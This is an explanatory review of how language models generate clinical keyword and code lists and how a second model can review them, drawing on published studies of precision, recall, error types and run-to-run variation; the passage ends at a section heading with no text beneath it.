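# Checking clinical keyword lists written by language models with a second model as reviewer

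## What a clinical keyword list does and what a review has to check

A clinical keyword list is a set of words or phrases that researchers use to find a clinical concept, such as heart failure or poor sleep, in records or other text. A computer searches the text for each term, and researchers use the matches to select patients for a study or measure how often a symptom appears. Clinicians and researchers used to write these lists by hand. Many now ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to propose the terms (the generator), then ask a second model, or the same one again, to check them (the reviewer). Few studies test this kind of review on keyword lists, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, especially making lists of diagnosis codes.

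### Notes, code descriptions and model output

The most familiar use of a clinical keyword list is to search clinicians' notes. *Development of a rule-based natural language processing algorithm to extract sleep information* (Sirrianni, Calloway and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of 359 terms for children's sleep, from "obstructive sleep apnea" to "bedwetting", built at a children's hospital in Ohio. The researchers ran the list on 300 notes from routine check-ups and counted a note as positive if it contained any of the main terms. Two annotators had read the same notes and found a sleep-related mention in 244 of them.

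Terms can also be used to search the short official descriptions of diagnosis codes. Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, wanted to compute a score of bodily wear and tear from ten measurements, several of which most patients lacked. When a measurement was missing, their algorithm searched the patient's diagnosis codes and recorded the measurement as unhealthy if any code's description contained all the words of a term listed for it. For example, if a description contained "diabetes", the algorithm recorded a missing test of long-term blood sugar as unhealthy. Twenty terms from clinicians matched 1,234 codes, so a single term could affect how the algorithm treated dozens of codes.

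Keyword lists can also be applied to text written by a language model. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 555 interviews about stressful experiences and asked whether each speaker showed signs of a psychiatric disorder. The speakers had also gone through a structured diagnostic interview, so the researchers could tell which answers were wrong. One model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, wrote a short rationale before each yes or no, and the researchers counted keywords in these rationales. They took the symptom keywords from standard questionnaires and added dictionaries for impaired functioning and for coping and support. Among people with post-traumatic stress disorder, the rationales contained an average of 6.34 symptom matches for those the model missed and 4.67 for those it identified. Zhu and colleagues infer that the model often detected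 symptoms but gave them too little weight.

The keyword counts may not support that inference. A sample rationale for depression in the paper reads "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness, or functional impairment". "Low mood", "anhedonia" and "hopelessness" are all in the depression dictionary, so a plain count records three symptoms even though the model found no clear reports of any of them. Zhu and colleagues describe no step for handling negation. A model that is going to answer "no" is likely to write such sentences, so some of the extra symptom words in the missed cases may refer to symptoms that the model ruled out.

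### Keyword lists and code lists

A code list does the same job as a keyword list, but its entries come from a standard vocabulary instead of being free words. Researchers also call it a value set, code set or concept set (Aslam, Walker and Abaho, 2025, *An automation framework for clinical codelist development validated with UK data*).

Three vocabularies come up constantly. ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It took effect in 1993, and ICD-11 succeeded it in 2022, according to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*. SNOMED CT is a more detailed terminology for health records, with more than 360,000 concepts according to SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links many such vocabularies. Its 2026 release has about 3.53 million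 concepts from 195 sources, according to the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which maintains it.

SNOMED CT gives each concept a number, a set of synonyms and a place in a hierarchy. For example, in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, bacterial pneumonia "is a" pneumonia, which "is a" infectious disease of the lung. Someone building a code list can therefore include a concept and everything beneath it. Free text has no such structure, so a keyword list has to spell out each variant.

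Code lists and keyword lists also fail differently. A search for codes misses whatever nobody coded. A keyword search searches the narrative text, so it can find complaints that never became a diagnosis, but it also picks up family history, side-effect warnings and conditions the doctor has ruled out. The Lotspeich study combines the two by using keywords to select codes.

### The errors

A term is wrong if it does not indicate the intended concept under the stated definition. Some wrong terms name a different condition. For example, a model proposed "pulmonary hypertension" to Lotspeich and colleagues. This is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, a separate disease from ordinary hypertension (high blood pressure), and the two clinicians who checked the matches did not accept it. People make this mistake too. The clinicians also rejected diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance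 unrelated to blood sugar, which had come in through the clinicians' own list.

Other terms are too broad. The clinicians had offered "infection" as a stand-in for a missing C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. That works for a human chart reviewer, who can pass over a urinary tract infection as irrelevant. The algorithm could not, and it filled in between 38 and 72 missing values, depending on the list, where the chart reviewers had filled in 10.

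The errors from a term that is too narrow are harder to notice, because its matches are correct. The sleep list contains "tosses and turns in sleep", which misses a note containing "tossing and turning all night". A shorter or more flexible phrase can fix this, but may be too broad.

Abbreviations are hard to leave out of a clinical keyword list because they are so common, but they can be ambiguous. *Diagnosis decoded*, a 2025 analysis of German discharge summaries, found at least one abbreviation in 92% of diagnosis sections. It gives the example of "CA", which can stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or "circa". A reviewer could miss this ambiguity on a list of cancer terms, where "CA" looks sensible.

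When the generator writes codes as well as words, it can also invent a code that has the right format but isn't in the vocabulary. A reviewer can find this error immediately by looking up the code. If the code is real but has the wrong meaning attached, finding the error takes a little more work, because someone has to read the official description.

The last kind of error is a missing term, which a reviewer won't find by checking the list line by line. Blake, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *CUI-Curate*, had clinicians assemble sets of UMLS concepts by hand and compared them with a larger pool. The handmade set for poor mobility lacked "unable to stand up" and "unable to transfer from chair to bed", both of which occur in real hospital notes. A misspelling can also leave a term off the list. The sleep list, as printed, has "bendryl" but not "Benadryl".

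### Right under which definition, and in which text

Most of these judgments depend on the study as well as the term. Aslam and colleagues give the example of asthma and exacerbation of asthma, which have separate SNOMED CT codes. A study of everyone with asthma needs both codes, but if a study separates the underlying diagnosis from episodes of worsening, the exacerbation code doesn't belong on the list for the diagnosis.

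Many terms are borderline. Blake and colleagues divide their terms into definitive ones, which strongly indicate the concept, and context-dependent ones, which need further clinical information. For fluid overload, 298 of the 321 concepts in their reference set were context-dependent. One question for poor mobility was whether to include multiple sclerosis, since many people with the disease have trouble walking but the diagnosis alone does not establish it. Two clinicians who judged the candidates independently agreed well on ischaemic stroke, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but their kappa for poor mobility was only 0.39. A reviewer given only the concept's name has to guess which borderline terms belong, and may flag one that the researchers wanted.

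The text being searched matters as much as the definition of the clinical concept. *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms* (2025) includes "brain fog" and "forgetting" under cognitive impairment in its lexicon for long COVID in children. These terms suit a search of doctors' notes but not a search of formal code descriptions. "Wheezing" can point to a sleep problem, but Sirrianni and colleagues removed it from the matching rule because it so often referred to asthma in the notes they searched.

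A keyword can produce false matches even when it belongs on the list. *Clostridioides difficile Infection in a Romanian Tertiary Care Hospital* (2026) compared a keyword rule for sepsis with manual coding of 144 records. The rule found every case but wrongly flagged 19 other records, which the researchers attributed to negated statements and lists of possible diagnoses. Their figures imply 57 true cases, so the rule's count of 76 was a third too high, even though any reviewer should approve the term. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (2025) describes a program that did check for negation but failed when a doctor had misspelt "denies". Such errors have to be fixed in the matching program, not by removing "sepsis" from the list, and a reviewer that sees only the terms cannot tell that a fix is needed.

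### Precision, recall and the weight of a common term

Two measures describe the quality of a list. Its precision is the share of its terms that are right:

precision = right terms on the list ÷ all terms on the list

Its recall is the share of all the right terms that it contains:

recall = right terms on the list ÷ all right terms that exist

The denominator of recall is the awkward part, since somebody has to decide which right terms exist.

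Researchers also calculate precision and recall for notes or patients, and the figures can differ widely from those for terms. Sirrianni and colleagues report a precision of 0.852, meaning that 242 of the 284 notes their list picked out contained a sleep-related mention. Its recall was 0.992, because it found 242 of the 244 that had one. An older list of 27 words for adults had a precision and recall of 0.857 on the same notes, so the extra vocabulary found 33 more relevant notes with almost no loss of precision. However, both precision figures make the lists look more selective than they are, because all the children had a sleep diagnosis and most of the notes mentioned sleep. A rule that picked out every note would have had a precision of 0.813. The long list wrongly picked out 42 of the 56 notes without a relevant mention.

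The word "sleep", one of 359 terms on the list, appeared in 71.4% of those 42 notes, so it was involved in most of the errors. Deleting it would not solve the problem, because it was also the most useful word on the list, appearing in 80.7% of the notes that did contain a mention. The same pattern occurs outside medicine. *The stack overflow recommendations dataset (SORD)* (2026) used keywords to collect recommendations from a programmers' forum and found that the word "support" caused about 87% of the false positives in the sample checked.

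Even terms for uncommon conditions differ widely in how often they occur. In *Use of a Novel Natural Language Processing Utility to Extract Structured Data* (2025), a search of hospital progress notes found the text pattern for central cord syndrome, a spinal injury, in 73 of 30,941 patients. The pattern for meningitis appeared in 276 of 10,000, a rate nearly twelve times as high.

An invented example shows how this affects a patient count. A list of 100 terms correctly finds 450 patients with some disease at a hospital. If 20 of the terms are wrong but rare, and each brings in two patients without the disease, the count rises to at most 490. If instead only one term is wrong, but it is a common word like "infection" that brings in 900 patients without the disease, the count rises to 1,350, and two thirds of those patients do not belong there. Yet the second list has the higher precision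 when judged by its terms, at 99% against 80%. A reviewer that caught all 20 rare errors on the first list would score very well but remove at most 40 patients from the count.

A list's recall can also be a poor guide to how many notes a search will miss. Many of the concepts that the automated method of Blake and colleagues missed did not occur anywhere in a sample of 10,000 hospital notes, so leaving them out would not have affected a search of those notes. A review therefore has to check how often a term matches as well as whether it is right, and the list does not show the frequency.

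### Who reviews, and with what

The simplest arrangement is for the user to ask the generator to check its list in the same conversation. In this form of self-review, the model still has the original request and its own answer in its context window, the text it can draw on when it writes a reply. Self-review can also take place in a new conversation, where the model receives only the list and whatever definition the user supplies. When Lotspeich and colleagues asked a model for the same list 20 times, they opened a new chat each time because earlier versions left in the context window could skew later ones. They were generating lists rather than reviewing them, but a review in the same conversation also exposes the model to its earlier answer.

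In cross-model review, a different model judges the terms. The hope is that it will not share the generator's mistakes.

Grounded review adds outside material, such as the vocabulary's entry for a term or a sample of notes in which the term occurs. Any model can do it, including the one that generated the list. Blake and colleagues' system is close to grounded review. A search program retrieves about 750 candidate concepts from the UMLS, and a language model then decides which to keep and whether each is definitive or context-dependent. Because the candidates come from the vocabulary, the model is sorting real entries rather than reviewing a list it wrote.

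Scoring any of these arrangements requires a reference standard, which is a set of judgments, usually by clinicians, that are treated as correct but can also be wrong. In the Romanian study, the manual coding recorded chronic kidney disease in two patients, while the keyword rule flagged 32. An audit found the disease plainly documented in most of the disputed records.

A reference standard determines which terms on the list are right or wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong terms that the reviewer flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of right terms that it flags. Neither rate counts terms missing from the list, which the reviewer can only propose, and only if asked.

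Suppose, as an invented example, that a condition has 220 correct terms. The generator lists 200 terms, of which 170 are correct and 30 are wrong, so 50 correct terms are missing. The reviewer then flags 22 terms, of which 12 are wrong and 10 are correct. If the researchers delete every flagged term, the list loses 10 correct terms and still contains 18 wrong ones.

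## How models write the lists and which errors they leave

Researchers can get a keyword list from a language model in two ways. They can name a concept and ask the model to generate terms, or they can give it entries from an existing vocabulary and have it score each one or select those that belong. Generated lists tend to omit correct terms and include ones that are wrong or too broad. Using an existing vocabulary avoids invented entries, but the model may keep far too many entries or reject correct ones.

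### Asking for terms freely

Lotspeich and colleagues used free generation to extend their clinicians' 20 search terms. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for "an exhaustive list of terms (avoiding acronyms)" for searching ICD-10 descriptions. The model received only the name of each measurement and whether high or low values were unhealthy. The researchers sent this request in 20 new chats and kept every term that appeared in any reply. They repeated this with a second prompt, which added the clinicians' terms as examples and told the model to include them.

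| List | Search terms | Matching ICD-10 codes | Matching codes found among 1,000 patients | Missing values filled in for 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own | 20 | 1,234 | 211 | 51 |
| Model, no examples | 393 | 12,151 | 782 | 89 |
| Model, with examples | 277 | 5,661 | 514 | 83 |
| Model, with examples, after clinicians' review | 115 | not reviewed beyond the sample | 421 | 73 |

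Giving the model examples made its list shorter and more focused. Lotspeich and colleagues also expected this list to be more clinically relevant, so they gave only this version to the clinicians. Nobody checked the 393 terms the model wrote without examples, so the share of wrong ones is unknown.

Two clinicians independently reviewed the 514 codes that the list with examples matched in the sample, and 421 (82%) met the lenient standard of endorsement by at least one of them. The 82% also overstates the accuracy of the model's additions, because the list repeated the clinicians' own terms. If those terms account for all 211 codes that the original list had matched, the model's additions added the other 303, and the clinicians may have endorsed as few as 210 of these (69%). The true share is somewhat higher, because some of the rejected codes came from the clinicians' terms.

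Besides pulmonary hypertension and diabetes insipidus, the clinicians rejected urinary tract infections and family histories of the listed diseases, which both came from the original 20 terms. A code for a family history of diabetes contains the word "diabetes" but describes a relative's illness. The clinicians could reject it because they saw the codes that each term matched. A reviewer who saw only the term "diabetes" on a list for high blood sugar would have had no reason to object.

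### What the longer lists did to the data

Human chart reviewers filled in 45 of the 100 patients' 413 missing values. Each of the model's two unreviewed lists filled in almost twice as many, and the reviewed list filled in 73. It is hard to tell how many of the extra values are right, because nobody took the measurements. The algorithm could only change a missing value to "unhealthy", so every wrong match made a patient look sicker.

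Most of the doubt concerns C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Lotspeich and colleagues ran the reviewed list on all 1,000 patients, and it marked 581 of the 955 missing values for this protein (61%) as unhealthy. The chart reviewers had marked only 10 in their 100 patients. The researchers conclude that such algorithms can recover missing data with accuracy similar to chart review, but these figures fit that conclusion poorly.

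The model was also little help with low levels of serum albumin, a blood protein, for which the clinicians had offered no terms. They approved a few terms that the model proposed, but these filled in no missing values, while the chart reviewers had found three.

### How much depends on the request

Free generation can be unstable. Adding examples to the prompt widened the list's reach in a 2025 version of the study but narrowed it in the 2026 version. *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues, 2025) used a model of the same name on the same patients, but asked for all 20 lists in one prompt and for terms to search "ICD" descriptions, without specifying ICD-10. The list without examples had 656 terms but matched only 539 codes, and it filled in three missing values. The list with examples had 950 terms and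 matched 1,853 codes.

The later list without examples matched about 31 codes per term, compared with fewer than one for the earlier version. The earlier version's longer phrases are a likely reason, since every extra word makes a match harder. The earlier lists had more terms but far fewer matches, although the 2026 paper describes them as having "far fewer" terms. The number of terms on a list is therefore a poor guide to how many codes it will match. Lotspeich and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the new prompts or from changes in the model over more than six months.

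Instructions can also make terms too narrow instead of too broad. *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System* (2025) describes two models that extracted keywords from a sentence about fluid in the abdomen and changes in its lining. Unless the researchers warned against overgeneralizing, the models often proposed "thickening" and "enhancement", which could describe many other findings on a scan. With the warning, they proposed "diffuse thickening" and "enhancement of the peritoneal surfaces". The second phrase is unlikely to match other findings, but it would miss a note containing "peritoneal enhancement", a variant the models also suggested.

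Models do much worse when they have to write codes from memory. Mukherjee, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Then Classify*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the titles of published code lists and the vocabularies it could use. On average, it produced 10% of the codes on the published list, and 17% of the codes it produced were right. Nearly half of its codes (48.6%) appeared nowhere in the collection of lists used for testing. Mukherjee and colleagues treat these as fabricated, although the figure would also include any real code that no list in the collection used. Results were best for diagnoses and close to zero for medications, where a list can contain hundreds of codes.

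The researchers then gave the same model a pool of candidate codes taken from the ten existing lists whose titles were most similar. On 95 lists of up to 50 codes, its recall rose from 9% to 46% and its precision from 13% to 28%. GPT-4o could evidently recognize many codes that it had failed to write. Newer models may remember more codes, but they would still often have to guess from the title what a list's makers wanted, because about 80% of the published lists had no description.

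### Selecting from a vocabulary

The most thorough way to select entries is to have the model judge every one. *Leveraging Large-Language Models for Medical Code List Creation*, a November 2025 conference abstract by Ochs, Sandu and colleagues, applies this method to the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which scores patients on 17 conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini gave each of 16,287 ICD-10 codes a relevance score for each condition. The researchers compared the results with code lists that another team published and validated in 2005.

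The reported figures are for the most lenient cut-off, which drops only the codes that scored zero. Across all 17 conditions, it lost one correct code. It also excluded 93.5% of the codes that did not belong, but so few codes belong to any one condition that the remaining 6.5% far outnumbered the correct ones. Only 6.1% of the surviving codes were correct. These percentages imply roughly 1,100 surviving codes per condition, of which fewer than 70 belonged. The method is useful for clearing away irrelevant codes before a review, but the resulting list is far from finished.

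Blake and colleagues reduce the number of entries before giving them to the model. Their system, CUI-Curate, converts each UMLS concept and a written description of the target into numbers that represent their meaning. It selects the 500 concepts closest to the target and adds others that the UMLS links to them, for a pool of about 750 candidates. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-32B five times each on five clinical concepts to filter these candidates.

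Both the search and the filter can miss correct entries. Blake and colleagues scored the filter only on the candidates that reached it, so overall recall is the filter's recall multiplied by the search's recall. The last column below shows this product for GPT-5.

| Clinical concept | Share of right entries that the search retrieved | Share of those that GPT-5 kept | Share on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
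| Chronic heart failure | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Left ventricular systolic dysfunction | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Poor mobility | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Fluid overload | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

These figures probably make the lists look slightly more complete than they are. The reference set came from a pool of concepts that several automated searches had found, so a correct concept that every search missed does not count as missing from a list.

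The result for fluid overload was poor, but nearly all the entries in its reference set were context-dependent. GPT-5 kept at least 95% of the definitive entries that reached it for every concept, while Qwen3-32B kept between 65% and 80%. GPT-5's precision was above 0.80 for every concept except chronic heart failure. Clinicians who built lists by hand with a vocabulary browser had lower recall, from 0.09 to 0.60, and typically spent one to two hours on each concept. GPT-5 took about 21 minutes and cost 88 cents.

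Some omissions came from the instructions. The researchers had told the model to exclude transient acute heart failure, and it dropped other terms for acute heart failure as well. It also missed terms for blockages of particular arteries that the description of stroke had not mentioned, and many near-identical mobility terms from physiotherapy.

A strict definition can make a model reject almost everything. In *Utility of Large Language Models for Concept Set Curation*, Anand, Ostropolets and colleagues (2024) had a recommendation program propose diagnoses for four diseases. They then asked two OpenAI models whether each diagnosis was "specific" to the disease, meaning that anyone with the diagnosis definitely has the disease. GPT-4o kept none of the correct diagnoses for type 1 diabetes or pulmonary hypertension, 9% for heart attack and 19% for rheumatoid arthritis. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo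 also kept none for pulmonary hypertension, but it kept at least 88% for each of the other three diseases. It also accepted many wrong diagnoses.

GPT-4o's explanations show that it misapplied the definition. It rejected "type 1 diabetes mellitus uncontrolled" because "uncontrolled" gives no new information about the type of diabetes. It rejected "first myocardial infarction" because not every heart attack is a first one, which reverses Anand and colleagues' test. Both models are now old, but the errors are a warning about selection in general. Almost all the terms on a list from such a filter would be right, so the list would look excellent to anyone who checked only those terms.

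### The same request, a different list

Language models write by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* uses "repeatability" for consistency across runs under identical conditions and "reproducibility" for consistency when the conditions change.

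In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much keywords vary. They gave three small open models transcripts of 111 people talking about daily life during a Covid lockdown. Each model estimated the speaker's anxiety and depression scores and cited keywords from the transcript as evidence. The researchers ran every model three times and compared the keywords using the Jaccard index, the number of keywords two sets share divided by the number of different keywords across both.

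Between runs of the same model, the average index ranged from 0.21 to 0.67, depending on the model and on whether the keywords concerned anxiety or depression. For two sets of equal size, this corresponds to about 35% to 80% of keywords in common. Between different models, the index was only 0.07 to 0.25, or roughly 13% to 40% of keywords in common. Although different models produced mostly different keywords, their scores for the same speakers correlated at up to 0.87.

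These keywords came from transcripts that averaged 152 words, so the figures may not carry over to lists that a model writes from memory. A short transcript limits the choice of words, which should make the sets more alike, but the models were small, and some of the differences may be trivial variants of the same phrase. Between 77% and 95% of the models' keywords appeared in the transcript, and the weakest model often substituted clinical labels such as "social withdrawal".

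Selection may be steadier, since every run starts from the same entries. Blake and colleagues describe their system's results as stable across five runs.

Lists made by people also vary widely. *Variation in Primary Care Diagnostic Codes Used to Define Health Conditions* compared 45 British code lists for eight conditions. The eight asthma lists contained between 39 and 247 codes. Agreement was moderate for depression (kappa 0.51), but below 0.25 for every other condition and worse than chance for autism and type 2 diabetes. So when two models produce different lists, neither is necessarily wrong, because the lists may reflect different definitions of the condition, especially if the prompt gave only its name.

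### Pooling the runs

Combining several runs, as Lotspeich and colleagues did, turns this variation to some use. If a term has probability *p* of appearing in one run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The formula also applies to wrong terms. Suppose a concept has 100 right terms, each with a 30% chance of appearing in a run, and the model might also write any of 400 wrong terms, each with a 2% chance. One run would give about 30 right terms and 8 wrong ones, a precision of 79%. Ten runs would give 97 right and 73 wrong. Twenty runs would give nearly all 100 right terms but 133 wrong ones, reducing precision to 43%. The last ten runs would add about 60 wrong terms and only three right ones.

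Lotspeich and colleagues found that the number of matching codes levelled off after about ten runs. This suggests that further runs would have matched few new codes, but the list could still lack correct terms that the model never writes, however many times it runs. The model could also have kept adding wrong terms without raising the count, because a new term may match only codes that a broader term already covers.

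Researchers could keep only the terms that appear in several runs. In the invented example, a rule requiring at least three appearances in 20 runs would keep about 96 right terms and 3 wrong ones. Real lists won't separate so cleanly, because some right terms are rare and a model that misunderstands a concept will repeat the same wrong term across runs.

Loweimi and colleagues recommend trusting only keywords that recur across runs or models, but one keyword that recurred in their own results is doubtful. The hesitation "erm" was a prominent anxiety keyword for all three models, and the researchers think that one of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, gave it too much weight. Speech-recognition software tended to delete hesitations. With transcripts from the smallest version of the software, the correlation between Phi-4's anxiety scores and the speakers' questionnaires rose from 0.47 to 0.50. The change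 is small for 111 people, but it fits the researchers' explanation.

A pooled list therefore leaves the reviewer with many terms to judge, a lot of them wrong, and the run counts can help the reviewer decide which need the closest look. Lotspeich and colleagues instead reduced the work by having clinicians review only the 514 codes that occurred in their patients. That was sensible for their study, but another hospital that adopted the model's list would have up to 5,147 matching codes that nobody had reviewed.

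The two versions of the study still differed after clinicians reviewed the lists. In the 2025 version, the clinicians endorsed 243 of 275 codes (88%), and the reviewed list marked 34% of the missing C-reactive protein values as unhealthy. The reviewed list in the 2026 version marked 61% of the missing values as unhealthy for the same 1,000 patients.

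## What second passes have caught in clinical terminology

The clinicians who checked the matches for Lotspeich and colleagues rejected almost one code in five. A few research teams have used a language model for this kind of check instead. Most of them worked on code lists and belong to Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international community that studies health data converted to a common format. OHDSI's researchers usually write their code lists, or concept sets, in SNOMED CT.

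### The same model, asked twice

Swerdel, Dymshyts and colleagues built concept sets for 15 conditions by running candidate concepts through OpenAI's GPT-4o in two passes (*Evaluating the effectiveness of using Large Language Models*, October 2025). For each condition, they picked a starting concept and collected its descendants (everything beneath it in the SNOMED CT hierarchy), then added suggestions from PHOEBE, a program that recommends related concepts. GPT-4o estimated what share of patients with each candidate in their records also have the condition, and the researchers kept the candidates with estimates of 95% or more. They then added all the descendants of the accepted concepts, gave the longer list to GPT-4o with the same prompt, and applied the same cutoff to get the final set.

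The second pass re-checked less than this description suggests. Adding the descendants of every accepted concept brought back any that GPT-4o had just rejected. So once GPT-4o had accepted the starting concept, it judged all its descendants again, and only the second judgment counted. A concept that PHOEBE suggested from elsewhere in the vocabulary usually had to pass twice, but many of its descendants were new to the list and were checked only once.

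For comparison, at least two experienced researchers built a concept set for each condition by hand. In ten of the 15 conditions, the model's set and the human set had most of their concepts in common. In the other five, the concepts that only the model had chosen outnumbered the shared ones. Swerdel and colleagues also looked at some of the differences and judged who was right:

| Condition | Only in the model's set | Only in the human set |
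|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Likely right: "Obesity monitoring", "Has seen dietitian – obesity". Likely wrong: "Increased body mass index", "Follow-up obesity assessment" | Likely right: "Childhood obesity", "Obesity in mother complicating childbirth". Likely wrong: "Localized adiposity", "Fat pad syndrome" |
| Angina | Many codes for heart attacks; "Angina control – good" | Likely right: "Atypical angina". Arguably wrong: "Chest pain", "Pleuritic pain" |
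| Plaque psoriasis | None described | "Psoriasis" |
| Nausea | Vomiting | None described |

The human sets were meant to be the reference standard, but they contained errors too, so a disagreement with them does not show that the model was wrong. It is also hard to decide which terms belong in a set. For example, it isn't obvious why "Obesity monitoring" belongs in a set for obesity and "Follow-up obesity assessment" does not.

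Some of these differences greatly changed which patients would enter a study. In a US insurance claims database, most patients matched both sets for 13 of the 15 conditions. Plaque psoriasis was an exception because the human set included the general code "Psoriasis", which brought in most of the patients. GPT-4o left this code out because it estimated that fewer than 95% of people with psoriasis have the plaque form. That follows the rule it was given, but researchers who need to find most patients might still want the general code. "Chest pain" had a similar effect on angina. For nausea, the model's set matched many patients that the human set did not, because GPT-4o accepted codes for vomiting on the grounds that at least 95% of people who vomit also have nausea.

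Swerdel and colleagues compare only the final sets with the human ones, so their results do not show what the second pass contributed. They do not report how many concepts it removed, or how many of those were wrong. Some of its misses can still be identified, because it had approved every concept in the final sets. They include "Increased body mass index" for obesity and the heart attack codes for angina. The second pass also approved vomiting for nausea, which is unsurprising, since the researchers had asked the same model the same question.

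Anand and colleagues tried a similar workflow in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and an early version of GPT-4o. Their second round extended the list more than it reviewed it. PHOEBE used the accepted concepts to suggest further ones, and the model judged those. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted between 31% and 57% of the wrong concepts, depending on the disease, and each of these could lead PHOEBE to suggest more wrong concepts. GPT-4o rejected most of the correct concepts, so PHOEBE had few or none to use in a second round. GPT-4o even rejected "Bilateral deformity of hands due to rheumatoid arthritis" for rheumatoid arthritis, on the grounds that other diseases also deform the hands.

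### A contest with human coders

Swerdel's workflow later did well in a direct comparison with people. OHDSI (2025) describes an October workshop, "Minds Meet Machines", in which more than 20 participants had 30 minutes to build concept sets for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis and deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein, often in the leg). Four AI workflows produced sets from the same clinical descriptions. In February 2026, OHDSI reported that a workflow combining PHOEBE with probability estimates from a language model was statistically non-inferior to the human coders on all six conditions tested, meaning that it was no worse by more than a margin set for the test.

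This is better evidence than the 15-condition study because clinical experts judged the codes on which the sets differed, and the organizers planned to hide from them who had chosen each code. However, any code that every human and AI set included counted as correct without examination, so an error shared by every set would have counted as a success, and a code missing from every set would not have counted against any of them. The overlap between human and machine codes was 94% for rheumatoid arthritis, so the experts had few codes to judge. It was below 24% for deep vein thrombosis, partly because the available codes could not express the narrow definition "acute proximal DVT". Half an hour was also very little time for the human side, since clinicians in the study by Blake and colleagues typically spent one to two hours on a concept.

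The result supports the workflow as a whole rather than the repeated check. The developers released the tool as an open-source package in April 2026. In *Phenelope*, Swerdel (2026) describes how GPT-4o accepts or rejects the starting concept's descendants, PHOEBE's suggestions, and the descendants of the suggestions it accepts. He lists no step in which the model judges an accepted concept again.

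### Checking lists that people wrote

A model reviewer has a clearer task when people have already written the list. Dymshyts, Swerdel and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 1,828 concept sets from OHDSI's public library in *Evaluating the OHDSI Phenotype library concept sets using Large Language Models* (October 2025). Hospitals and insurers often record codes from other systems, such as ICD-10, which OHDSI's vocabulary translates into SNOMED CT. The researchers asked GPT-4o about these original codes instead of the sets' SNOMED CT concepts, to see what each set would pick up in real data. They included only codes that made up at least 2% of a set's records, so the review covered the codes with the most influence on a study.

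This produced 11,855 pairs of a concept set and a code. For each pair, the model received the set's name and the code with its description, wrote reasons for and against including the code, and gave a verdict. It flagged 912 concepts as possibly not belonging, across 200 of the library's 584 patient definitions.

Some of the model's flags were very good. It objected to lymphocytopenia in a set for "Neutropenia or Agranulocytosis". Lymphocytopenia is also a shortage of white blood cells, but of a different kind. The model also found Paxlovid, a Covid-19 treatment, in a set of HIV drugs. One of Paxlovid's two ingredients, ritonavir, is also used in HIV treatment, so a search by ingredient returns the combination. In the same way, a set of drugs for irregular heartbeat included an injection of lidocaine with epinephrine, a local anesthetic. Dymshyts and colleagues say human reviewers usually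 overlooked such combinations, which sit deep in the hierarchy.

Other flags were mistaken. The model rejected "Posterior cyclitis" from a set for anterior and intermediate uveitis (inflammation inside the eye) because the name contains "posterior". Anatomically, the condition is a form of intermediate uveitis.

A clinician then reviewed 100 random approvals and 100 random flags. All 100 approvals were right, as were 57 of the flags. The other 43 flags needed more context because the set's name did not make clear what its authors wanted. For example, a set called "Myalgia" (muscle pain) contained a code for narrowed leg arteries that cause pain on walking. That code belongs only if the authors meant to include underlying causes.

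On these figures, the model could have caught anywhere from about 60% to 100% of the wrong codes. If each flagged concept counts as one pair, the model approved about 10,940 pairs. A sample of 100 approvals contained no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 330 wrong codes among all the approvals. If 57% of the flags were right, the model caught about 520 wrong codes. Checking more approvals would narrow the estimate. The clinician's verdicts may also lean towards the model's, since Dymshyts and colleagues describe no blinding.

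Giving the reviewer a fuller definition might resolve some of the unclear cases. In *Improving VSAC to OMOP Mapping Using LLM Assisted Curation*, Barrett, Liu and colleagues (2025) translated six published code lists into OHDSI's standard vocabulary and asked GPT-4o to find translations that no longer fitted. They gave the model a description of each list with its inclusion and exclusion criteria. Four informatics specialists judged the same 283 translations, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

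The model and the specialists agreed on relevance in 99% of cases, averaged across the lists. But the specialists considered only four of the 283 translations out of scope. According to the reported counts, the model flagged two of those four, along with two that belonged. It was therefore correct on 279 translations, the same number a reviewer would get right by approving everything. The test had too few out-of-scope translations to show whether the model could find them.

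One disagreement in the study also raises doubts about the reference standard. The translation had turned "Type 1 diabetes mellitus with periodontal disease" into plain "Periodontal disease". GPT-4o wanted to exclude it because the word "diabetes" had gone. Barrett and colleagues list this as a disagreement with the human experts, but the model had a good reason, since a search for gum disease would bring in many people without diabetes. (The paper's examples show the model excluding all four of the translations whose relevance was in dispute, which is hard to square with its counts.)

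### A second look at uncertain verdicts

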